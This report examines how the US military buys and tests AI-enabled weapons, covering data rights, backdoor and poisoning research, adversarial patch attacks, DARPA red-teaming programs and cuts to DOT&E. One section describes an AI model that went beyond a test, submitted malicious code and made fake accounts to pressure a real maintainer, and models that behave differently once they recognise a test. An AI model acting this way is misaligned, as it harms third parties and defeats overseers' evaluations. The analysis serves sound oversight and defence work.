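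The integrator would have a fairly good record of the fine-tuning but very little information about the pretraining. If the subcontractor started again from a better-documented base model, such as one pretrained on ImageNet, a tester could at least examine the pretraining data. ImageNet is a public collection of more than a million labeled photographs.

### What the government may do with what it receives

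Even when a record of a model's origins exists, the government may use it only as the contract allows. According to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), AI is not a separate procurement category, and the existing rules on data rights apply. Under those rules, the government's rights in software depend mainly on who paid to develop it.

| Rights | When they usually apply | What the government may do |
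|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The government paid for all the development | Use, change and release the software for any purpose, and let others do so |
| Government-purpose | The government and the company shared the cost | Share it with other contractors for government work but not for commercial use; the rights usually become unlimited after five years |
| Restricted | The company paid for everything and does not sell the software commercially | Run each copy on one computer at a time, keep backups, and show it to outsiders only in limited cases |
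| Commercial license | The company sells or licenses the software to the public | Whatever the company's ordinary license allows, if it is consistent with federal law |

A right to use data does not include a right to receive it, so a program office could have unlimited rights in the subcontractor's labels and still never see them if the contract did not require their delivery. A standard clause lets the government order data and software generated under a contract for up to three years after it accepts the goods. That clause would not cover photographs that the research group collected before the contract.

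How these rules classify a model's trained parameters, also called weights, is unsettled. The rules treat software and technical data differently. They define software as programs and the related material someone would need to recreate them, excluding databases. Parameters resemble a database because they are a list of numbers that a program reads. But they also serve the function that written code serves in other software, and the recognizer is useless without them. The long-standing definitions do not mention trained parameters, and there appears to be no court decision on the question.

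Whether the parameters count as software or technical data could affect what the army may do with them. If the subcontractor developed the recognizer entirely with its own money and the parameters count as software, the government gets restricted rights. It may hire another company to correct faults, under certain conditions, but may run each copy on only one computer at a time. If the parameters count as technical data, the government can copy them freely inside its own organizations but generally can't give them to another company without permission.

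Mixed funding makes this harder. In the example, private money paid for the base model and government money paid for the fine-tuning. Officials are supposed to divide an item into its smallest practical parts and determine who paid for each, but fine-tuning can change every parameter in the file, so no part of it can be attributed to government money alone. Engineers can avoid the problem by leaving the base model unchanged and training a small add-on, called an adapter, that is stored in a separate file. A program office can also negotiate a license that states what the government may do with each of the parameters, images, labels and training logs.

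### GAO's review of 13 acquisitions

GAO published the best public evidence on how agencies handle these terms in April. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), auditors studied 13 purchases at four agencies, read 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials in charge. Four of the purchases were at the Department of Defense:

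- Maven, which searches imagery for possible targets that people then assess
- Cyclops, which is meant to improve targeting for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle
- Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared infrastructure and testing for AI
- NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot

GAO chose the 13 for variety, so they do not show how common any problem is.

Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, called data ownership and intellectual property a challenge. Some who ran the more established programs said the government should care more about owning data than about buying algorithms. Maven's lawyers, program staff and contracting staff spent two days working out what rights they needed, and officials still wanted more training on the contract clauses. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share a damage-assessment model's results with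 state partners because they had not obtained the rights when they signed the contract.

Some contracts also lacked testing terms. The Department of Defense first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities quickly, and officials then could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance measures before they award follow-on contracts. Another FEMA team used an existing contract to save time, but could not require the vendor to test its planning tool after the award. To learn about vendors at lower cost, Maven's officials gave several of them small contracts and tried their products before committing to a larger purchase.

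None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from these purchases, because their policies did not require it. FEMA officials learned that the damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not write down these findings, which would have interested anyone buying an image recognizer. FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months. The Department of Defense agreed with GAO's recommendation to require officials to collect such lessons and submit them to a shared repository. GAO did not examine whether a missing contract term had ever led to a fault in a weapon.

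### Why origins matter for security

If someone tampers with a recognizer so that it ignores a tank with a certain painted mark, engineers call the mark a trigger and the hidden behavior a backdoor.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues (October 2025), reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish whenever they met a certain phrase. That number held for every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. The result contradicts the earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control some fixed share of the training data, which would have made very large collections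 safer.

This result applies only partly to the munition, because the models read text, the planted behavior was simple and harmless, and nobody has shown that the number stays constant for vehicle recognizers. But in 2021, Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis reported that 300 altered pictures among 3 million were enough to plant a backdoor in a model that learned from captioned photographs. A backdoor can also partly survive fine-tuning. In 2017, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg planted one in an experimental recognizer of American road signs and then retrained the recognizer on Swedish signs. The trigger still reduced its accuracy by about 25% on average. An attacker could therefore plausibly plant a backdoor in the munition through the research group's millions of public photographs, even though the group doesn't know about the weapon.

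Inspecting the finished model may not reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, proves two results under standard cryptographic assumptions. First, a dishonest developer can add a backdoor to any classifier, including an image recognizer, such that testers who only feed in inputs and read the outputs could not, in any practical amount of time, find an input on which the altered and honest models differ. Second, a developer can plant a backdoor that no practical method can detect, even if the inspector has all the parameters and the training data. To do this, the developer trains the model correctly on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers that training uses.

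The second proof covers certain simple kinds of network, not the deep networks in modern recognizers, so it does not show that a backdoor in the munition would be undetectable to someone with the file. The backdoor in the first proof would be hard to use on the battlefield because its trigger depends on precise control of the numbers in the input, and an enemy who paints a tank has little control over what a moving camera records. Triggers that would work outdoors are probably cruder, which gives testers a better chance of finding them.

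Even so, the proofs limit what any record can reveal. An error-free data card would not show that someone had tampered with the random numbers. To rule that out, the government would have to choose the seed itself and repeat the training, or trust the people who trained the model. Provenance mostly helps by narrowing the list of people who could have planted a fault. If the subcontractor trained on images that only the government had handled, an outsider could not have altered them, whereas almost anyone could have posted a photograph that the research group later collected.

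### What Congress required for fiscal 2026

Congress addressed several of these problems in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the defense secretary 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover tampering with models, attacks through suppliers, and malicious code hidden in model files. The secretary also had to report to the armed services committees by August 31 on topics including the risks of models from foreign countries of concern.

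Section 1513 could affect contractors more. Under AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the secretary must develop a security framework that covers poisoned data and other supply-chain risks, and then change the defense acquisition rules "or take other similar action" to make contractors follow it. The framework applies to a model's parameters, source code and training data. Congress required a progress update by June 16 but set no deadline for finishing the framework. It also told the secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

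The section does not fully cover bought-in models because it applies only to an entity that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under a contract or other agreement with the department. In the example, the integrator has such a contract, but the subcontractor and the research group do not. The rules will apply to the subcontractor only if the department requires integrators to pass them on, and the section places no obligations on the research group.

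AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) calls for a team, led by the head of the department's AI office, to write a standard framework for assessing models by June 1, 2027. The framework must require documentation of how developers built a model. The department must then assess all its "major" AI systems by January 1, 2028, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A munition that a few hundred soldiers operate could therefore be exempt. In *The NDAA* (2026), Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold criticize the threshold because some of the most powerful systems may have few users.

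The plainest rule on origins, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, bars contractors from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer or related firms to perform a defense contract. The secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, military operations and critical missions. Other Chinese developers are not automatically barred. Congress told the secretary only to consider excluding AI that poses a national security risk and comes from companies that are based in China or certain other countries, or that appear on certain US government lists. Alibaba, which publishes open-weight models that can interpret images, is one such company. Contractors may therefore still be free to use its models unless the secretary issues guidance or another rule applies.

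The integrator has to know which model the subcontractor started from to obey even the narrow ban. The law firm Freshfields advises that the definition requires contractors to investigate a model's origins and ownership. Congress did not say whether the ban covers a model that an American company has fine-tuned from one of DeepSeek's. A separate Department of Homeland Security order for civilian agencies is clearer. It requires them to also remove other companies' products that were developed using DeepSeek, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026).

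#### Progress so far

Little is public about the department's progress. Basumallik and colleagues listed the June deadlines in a July review but did not report whether the department had met them. No security framework for contractors appears to have been public by early December. The department is required to balance cost and security, and Basumallik and colleagues expect it to favor speed, given Hegseth's January strategy.

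Congress wanted the Section 1513 framework to extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which defense contractors show that they protect sensitive information, but that scheme has also weakened. In July the department suspended its next phase, which was due to start in November. According to the Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), buyers may now ask contractors for self-assessments, though the underlying security standard still applies. The department revised the same set of acquisition rules again on September 3, according to the blog Inside Government Contracts.

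Those rules also give the government the power to exclude supply chain risks, which was at issue in Anthropic's California case. This power covers information technology for weapons, but only where less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The government can use it to remove a supplier it distrusts, but not to require documentation of how a trusted supplier trained its model.

### Whether such demands drive suppliers away

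Each item in a full record requires the supplier to spend money, reveal confidential information or both. An AI company that earns most of its income from civilian customers can decline to sell, and the army may then get a recognizer that is better documented but performs worse.

Most of the evidence for this objection concerns other kinds of paperwork. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* attributes the July suspension partly to contractors' difficulty in meeting existing standards. Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders* reports that procurement lawyers and advocacy groups warned of delays when the department proposed to extend disclosure of foreign ownership to 38,000 contractors. GAO found that agencies sometimes use agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules to attract companies worried about their intellectual property,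 though its earlier work had found that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

The Army rejected a proposal to license AI for the XM-30 at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet, and is looking for cheaper terms. A supplier would presumably ask for more if it also had to open its training records, and the Army would have little power to refuse if few others could do the job.

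The department is a large customer and can use that position to set terms, as a bill introduced by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would do. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report who has access to their models' parameters and any unauthorized access or sabotage, and to certify every 90 days that their information is still accurate. The bill has not become law, and its threshold would probably leave out the munition's subcontractor. That subcontractor may depend on military sales and so be more willing to accept such terms, but less able to pay for the work.

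The objection is much stronger against some demands than others. A developer can automatically record the base model's version, the seed, the settings and the hash of every file during training, at almost no cost and without revealing how it chose its images. A program office has little reason to buy a recognizer that selects targets from a company that won't provide these records. Handing over the images asks more of the developer. If it refuses, a neutral company could hold a copy and release it only after an accident. Reconstructing records for an existing model is the most expensive demand and is sometimes impossible, so it makes most sense for the few models whose errors could kill people.

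The department could measure the effect of these demands on its own purchases. It could ask bidders to price the training records as a separate option and publish how many declined and what the others charged. For small purchases of similar models, it could demand the records in half of the solicitations, chosen at random, and compare the number of bids and the accuracy of the winning models between the two halves.

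To measure how much the records improve security, the department could again compare two teams, only one of which sees them. A government laboratory could prepare 40 vehicle recognizers and secretly give half of them a fault, such as a backdoor, a batch of wrong labels or a base model other than the one on the bill of materials. If the team with the records found twice as many faults and the records raised the price by 5%, program offices would have good reason to pay for them. If both teams found about the same number, the suppliers' complaint would be largely right.

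## What adversarial testing finds and who is able to do it

Neither training records nor random trials account for an enemy who will look for whatever makes the munition's recognizer fail and then do it as often as possible. In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, a team plays that enemy's part while engineers still have time to respond to what the team finds.

### Searching for the worst case

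Ordinary testers try to match the conditions the weapon will meet and then count its errors. A red team chooses each trial because it expects an error. Suppose a team tries to hide a tank from the recognizer in 40 different ways, and 12 of them work. The program office can then fix those 12 weaknesses or restrict the weapon's approved uses to avoid them. The 30% success rate depends on the team's skill, so it doesn't measure how often the recognizer will fail in use. A more skilled team might have succeeded 25 times and a less skilled one three times.

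Ordinary testers will probably miss a trick that turns up by chance in one test scene in 10,000. But an enemy who learns that it works can use it often, as with the tanks parked on roads in the earlier example.

When a team finds no flaws, it has shown only that it did not find any with the access and time it had. Its report is therefore of little use unless it records who was on the team, what they could see, what they tried and how long they had.

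Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered, with a method biologists use to count animals. If one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. The teams have found 18 between them, so about 12 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance.

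### What each level of access allows

A red team with access only to outputs shows the recognizer images and reads the boxes, labels and scores it returns. The team can alter an image slightly, keep the change if the score for "tank" drops, and try again. This takes many attempts and is harder still if the munition displays a box without a score.

A team that has the model's parameters can calculate which changes to an image would most increase the model's error. This is the reverse of training, because the team holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image. A team that also has the training data can look for gaps, such as a lack of images of tanks under nets, and for signs of poisoned images.

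An integrator can often see only the model's outputs. The munition's builder has a parameter file, but a supplier could instead deliver an encrypted file or a locked computer module, and commercial software licenses often forbid buyers to reverse-engineer a product. A supplier that competes with the integrator is especially likely to insist on such terms.

Anyone can download the public base model, so an enemy may have better access to that part of the recognizer than the integrator does. In 2018, Bolun Wang, Yuanshun Yao and colleagues showed that an attacker with only a public base model could design images that fooled recognizers other people had built from it. The attack worked best when the builders had left most of the base model unchanged, and less well when they had retrained all of it. The munition's subcontractor had only several thousand military images, so it may well have left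 much of the base model unchanged.

The integrator can use the same method for its own tests, which is one more reason to demand the name of the base model. If it knows the name, it can download the model, design attacks on it, and show the resulting images to the sealed recognizer.

### Tests on physical objects

An enemy has to fool the recognizer with paint or physical objects rather than by editing image files. When DARPA launched its first large program in this field in 2019, its example was an altered stop sign that a recognizer read as a 45 mph speed limit. Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues had published that experiment in 2018. They had full access to a network that classified American road signs, and they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign that a person could still read easily. The network misread the sign in every photograph taken from fixed positions and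 in 84.8% of the video frames they used from a moving car.

The network in that experiment received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas the munition's recognizer is a detector and has to find the vehicle in the whole scene. In late 2017, when an early version of the work was circulating, Jiajun Lu and colleagues showed that the altered signs did not fool two standard detectors.

Eykholt and colleagues then designed new patterns against one detector. Indoors, that detector missed the stop sign in more than 85% of video frames. Outdoors, it missed the sign in 72.5% of frames when a printed poster covered the whole sign and in 63.5% when the sign carried only stickers. The researchers also tried the poster on a second detector, which they had not designed it for. The second detector missed the sign in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

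The attack therefore lost about half its strength when it had to work both outdoors and on an unfamiliar model. Even 40% would matter to a tank crew, but this is a percentage of frames, not of munition strikes prevented. A munition that fails to detect a tank in one frame may detect it in the next, so the effect in combat depends on how many frames the munition must detect the tank in before it dives.

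Some attacks need no special pattern. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre recounts how Marines spent six days walking around a DARPA robot so that its recognizer could learn to detect people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot without being detected. All eight succeeded, some by somersaulting and two by hiding under a cardboard box. This anecdote concerns an experimental system, but a red team that had seen the training images of people walking might have predicted the result.

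### The Defense Department's programs

DARPA launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019. Existing defenses protected against specific attacks that their designers knew in advance, and GARD was meant to produce broader ones. In December 2021 DARPA released Armory, a testbed in which researchers can run repeatable attacks on their own defenses. It draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public library of attacks and defenses. According to Executive Gov (2021), GARD also used a public dataset of real-world patch attacks. A patch is a printed pattern placed in a scene to cause a false detection. A. Braunegg and colleagues created the dataset by photographing patches in public places more than 1,000 times. They found that a patch could produce the intended false detection when its designers knew the model, and sometimes when they did not.

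According to budget documents cited by DefenseScoop (2024), GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and its products were to move to other parts of the department. DARPA's Matt Turek said that the program had built state-of-the-art defenses and that the Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of the tools. That office also paid for HEART, an extension of the toolbox for people who test military AI.

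These tools test models, but a weapon is much more than a model. In March 2025 DARPA began recruiting teams for a program on whole systems, described in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (DARPA, 2025). Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, told bidders in slides of the same title (2025) that "operational AI red-teaming does not exist" and that the department had no test range for such teams and no proper guidelines for certifying them. Six years after GARD began, the department could attack a recognizer on a computer but had no established way to attack one in the field.

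SABER plans two nine-month exercises, each with four one-week experiments. In the first exercise, the red team will try to slow a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it will try to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance and strikes. The team will receive no passwords or parameters beforehand, so it must obtain whatever access it needs, much as an enemy would. It may attack the sensors, the data links and the retraining process as well as the model. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model, and that companies were red-teaming language models but not the older kinds of machine learning inside battlefield systems.

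DARPA will score the red team with this formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1, and the θs are weights that add to 1. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 10 miles per hour, so P is 0.5, and that T is 0.4 and C is 0.3. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the score is 1/0.425, or about 2.35. DARPA wants the score to rise 40% over each exercise. The red team could achieve that by slowing the vehicle to about 5 miles per hour, or by making the same attack much faster and cheaper. A rising score therefore means that the red team has improved, and the speeds are better evidence about the vehicle.

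BAE Systems has a $3.9 million SABER contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If that contract coincides with the program's 24-month schedule, the drone exercise will end in early 2028. No results appear to be public yet.

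In January 2025, the Chief Digital and AI Office published results from a pilot that did not involve weapons. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three language models, according to Fox, in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. They used the models to summarize medical notes and as a medical advice chatbot. They found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025). Nobody can turn the 800 into an error rate for either use without knowing how many attempts the participants made and how they chose them.

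### Language models that recognize a test

Attacks on language models mostly use words. For example, the headquarters model that proposes targets reads surveillance reports, and an enemy who got text into a report might be able to hide an instruction in it. Developers often build some random variation into a model's answers, so testers may need many trials to trigger a fault. *AI Red Teaming*, from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, discusses this concern.

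A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. An image recognizer does not reason about its situation, but a backdoor in one can also stay inactive throughout testing.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well several models could break into simulated computer networks. It had left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people or organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures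 in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although when asked separately it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. Asking a model questions therefore gives testers little information about what it will do during a long task. When the researchers also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

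Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that newer models were cautious because they recognized a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's newer models more often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, and that models that noticed this generally did not attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognized the simulation so often that the researchers left it out of the replay results.

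A calculation shows why this weakens the evidence. Suppose two models each misbehave 10% of the time when they do not detect a test, and never when they do. If the older model detects 20% of tests, testers will see it misbehave 8% of the time. If the newer one detects 80%, they will see it misbehave 2% of the time. The newer model looks four times safer even though the two are equally dangerous in real use.

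Anthropic's own measurements also show that its models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 and, in 43% of audit transcripts, found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changes as a result.

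Models also mistake real situations for simulated ones. Mythos 5 often described the real maintainer as simulated and gave poor reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. Armed forces try to make exercises resemble operations, so a planning model could plausibly mistake a real operation for an exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's output describes the test as a simulation. Good behavior deserves less weight if the model may have recognized the test. Testers can try to remove clues that reveal the test or, if they have access to the model's internals, suppress the signs of recognition there and see whether its behavior changes. The AISI researchers could read all the models' unsummarized reasoning, but a program office would have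 to negotiate for that access.

### Who could do the testing

The people who know most about a model usually have the most to lose from a bad result.

| Tester | Usual access | Conflict of interest | What the contract has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own training data, parameters and failed versions | A serious weakness could cost it the sale | Whether it must report what it finds |
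| Integrator | The whole weapon, but often only the model's outputs | A late delivery costs it money | Whether its license lets it attack the model or take it apart |
| Government | Whatever the program office obtained | The program office wants its weapon on schedule, though independent testers answer to someone else | Access to parameters and training data, if necessary at the supplier's site |
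| Third party | Whatever the others agree to show it | It may want more work from whoever pays it | Who hires it, and who may read its report |

An outside tester can lose access to a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) cited reports that AISI would not be able to test new models from the two companies. A contract can give a military tester more secure access, provided the program office asks for it before choosing a supplier.

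Outside testers make mistakes too. In some of AISI's hacking challenges, the instructions declared off limits a network that the model needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack that network in 7 of 10 runs with these instructions, according to XenoSpectrum. The model still broke a rule, but it couldn't have completed the task as intended without doing so.

A sensible arrangement for the munition would have the government choose and pay the red team. The contract would require the subcontractor to provide the model's parameters and answer the team's questions, and the integrator would supply munitions and a range crew. The contract should also state how many days the team gets, who must fix what it finds, and whether the team may test the repaired version. If a weakness comes from the base model, the program office should be free to warn other offices whose weapons use the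 same model.

### Whether laboratory attacks matter in combat

A skeptical program manager could refuse to pay for adversarial testing. DARPA's *SABER* page acknowledges that nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. On a battlefield, the light changes, the camera moves and mud can cover a pattern painted to fool the model. The enemy may not know which model it faces, and it already has nets, smoke and decoys, which are cheap and require no expertise in machine learning.

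An enemy can learn how to fool the model. Some munitions will fail to explode, and each may contain the model's parameters. DARPA treats stealing a model's parameters as a legitimate move in its exercises. Tank crews can also see which vehicles survive and copy what was done to them, without understanding why it works. Nets and decoys are a reason for adversarial testing, because a red team can use them too.

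On present evidence, carefully designed patterns look less dangerous to the munition than ordinary camouflage, decoys and gaps in the training data, all of which an enemy can exploit without access to the model. A red team with ten days should probably spend most of them testing the munition outdoors against these, and the rest on attacks that use the model's parameters.

SABER's exercises could show whether that split is right. The red team could attack the same recognizer, first in the laboratory and then in the field, with ordinary camouflage, patterns designed from the public base model, and patterns designed from the full parameters. If camouflage hid 30% of tanks outdoors and the best pattern hid 35%, the skeptics would be mostly right, and program offices could spend little on such attacks. If a pattern designed from the base model alone hid 70%, any weapon with a recognizer built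 on that model would need urgent attention.

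## Whether the government can still check contractors' evidence

Suppose the subcontractor reports that the munition's recognizer finds 95% of tanks. The integrator copies the figure into its safety file, and the program office copies it from there into the test strategy. Three organizations vouch for the number, but only the subcontractor has measured it. If the subcontractor accidentally left training images in its test set, all three are wrong. An integrator that had trained the model itself could find the mistake through its own engineers, but one that bought the model may be unable to. The first real check may then come from a government tester who has new images and no stake in the sale.

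That tester usually belongs to the military service buying the weapon. DOT&E seldom runs tests itself. For programs on its oversight list, its staff judge whether the service's test plan is adequate, observe the testing, and report their own conclusions to the defense secretary and Congress. A DOT&E official who understood image recognizers could reject a test plan for the munition that placed every tank in a field.

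### The cuts at DOT&E

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to reduce its civilian workforce. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30, found that the resulting changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. DOT&E had 126 authorized civilian posts before the order, with people in 106 of them, and 30 posts after it, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. GAO also broke down the authorized civilian posts by area:

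| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The first column accounts for 89 of the 126 posts. The other 37 may have belonged to two directorates that DOT&E abolished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). One of the two handled policy and emerging technologies, which would normally include AI.

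Since June 2025, cyber assessment has regained nine of its ten posts, but land warfare, which would presumably oversee the invented munition, has regained five of 19. Air warfare, which would probably oversee the uncrewed fighters, has regained six of 14.

Hegseth also ended contractor support within seven days. Much of that support came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that manages the department's raw test data. The stoppage disrupted DOT&E's access to those data for about two months. A similar gap could be serious for a learned component, because officials need the old version's results to tell whether a retrained recognizer has become worse. DOT&E also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs.

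DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had been given more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They said they especially lacked expertise in electronic warfare, according to Military Times. That would matter for the munition because jamming can cut the link its operator uses to confirm targets.

The remaining staff also have less standing. DOT&E's deputy directors used to be senior executives, roughly equal in rank to two-star generals. Officials one level down now do those jobs alongside their own, and may have to tell a general that a test plan is inadequate. DOT&E's director told GAO that he was working to turn the deputy jobs into supervisory posts, though still at the lower grade.

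The oversight list shrank too, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Some programs left because they had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even so, the number of programs per authorized civilian post rose from about two before the cuts to nearly four in January 2026, if the list had not changed by then.

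### Weapons on the middle tier

In 2015, Congress created the middle tier of acquisition, a pathway for weapons that a military service can prototype or field within about five years. These programs skip many of the steps in a traditional program. The pathway suits products that improve quickly, so a program office might well choose it for a munition with a machine-learning component.

The law does not explicitly place middle-tier programs under DOT&E's oversight, but DOT&E can add them to its oversight list. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs, and by February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the middle-tier pathway to avoid some operational and live-fire testing requirements. GAO reported this as a concern but did not identify a service that had done it.

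The department's manual on testing AI-enabled weapons applies to every pathway, so an Army program office that bought the munition through the middle tier would still have to give its testers the training data. But if the munition was not on DOT&E's list, perhaps nobody outside the Army would notice if the data never arrived. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier programs in some form.

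The shortcomings that GAO earlier found in the department's test policies also affect the middle tier. GAO made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to a letter to Hegseth from two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

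### Reasons, savings and the 2027 budget

Hegseth wrote in his order that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work at DOT&E that slowed the delivery of the best weapons to troops. The department said the change would return DOT&E to the oversight role that Congress intended and give the military services more power, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. In a speech that November, Hegseth explained the wider policy: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that he would accept more faulty purchases so that fewer troops went into battle without the equipment they needed.

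He expected to save more than $300 million a year. DOT&E's account was $348.7 million in fiscal 2025, so taking the whole saving from it would leave less than $50 million. The Department of War requested $112.4 million for the account in fiscal 2027, according to its *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). That is about a third of the $336.1 million Congress provided for 2026, and about $236 million below the 2025 figure. The saving is less than 0.1% of the $344 billion the department requested for all research, development and testing. The case for the cuts therefore depends much more on whether they save time than on how much money they save.

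Although the department is cutting some spending on tests, it requested $3.8 billion for test and evaluation science and technology, up from about $1.7 billion in 2026. Better simulators and instruments could help anyone who tests a recognizer, but the government would still need officials who can reject a poor test plan.

Congress does not appear to have passed a final 2027 defense spending law by early December, so the 2027 figure is not settled. A subcommittee draft in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give DOT&E $127.4 million, 13% more than the request but 62% less than in 2026. The full House Appropriations Committee approved its defense spending bill on June 24 by 34 votes to 27, as Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert's FY 2027 defense spending bill* reported. In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft of its bill.

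Members of both parties have questioned the cuts. In June 2025 the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee noted a growing need for independent testing and asked Hegseth to explain them (Bertuca 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*). Section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 then required the defense secretary to request enough money for DOT&E's director to carry out the office's legal duties. Nobody has shown publicly whether the requested $112.4 million is enough. DOT&E was still analyzing its workforce and workload in June, two months after the department published the request. It had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganization had affected testing.

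The public can now see less of DOT&E's work. By July 31, 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to two lawmakers, Warren and Norcross. Outsiders could learn from those reports, for example, that the Navy's live shots of the LRASM had taken place only in benign conditions. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported at the end of August that Warren and Norcross were demanding an explanation. The law they cite requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of a restricted report, and they argue that Congress always meant the public to have it as well.

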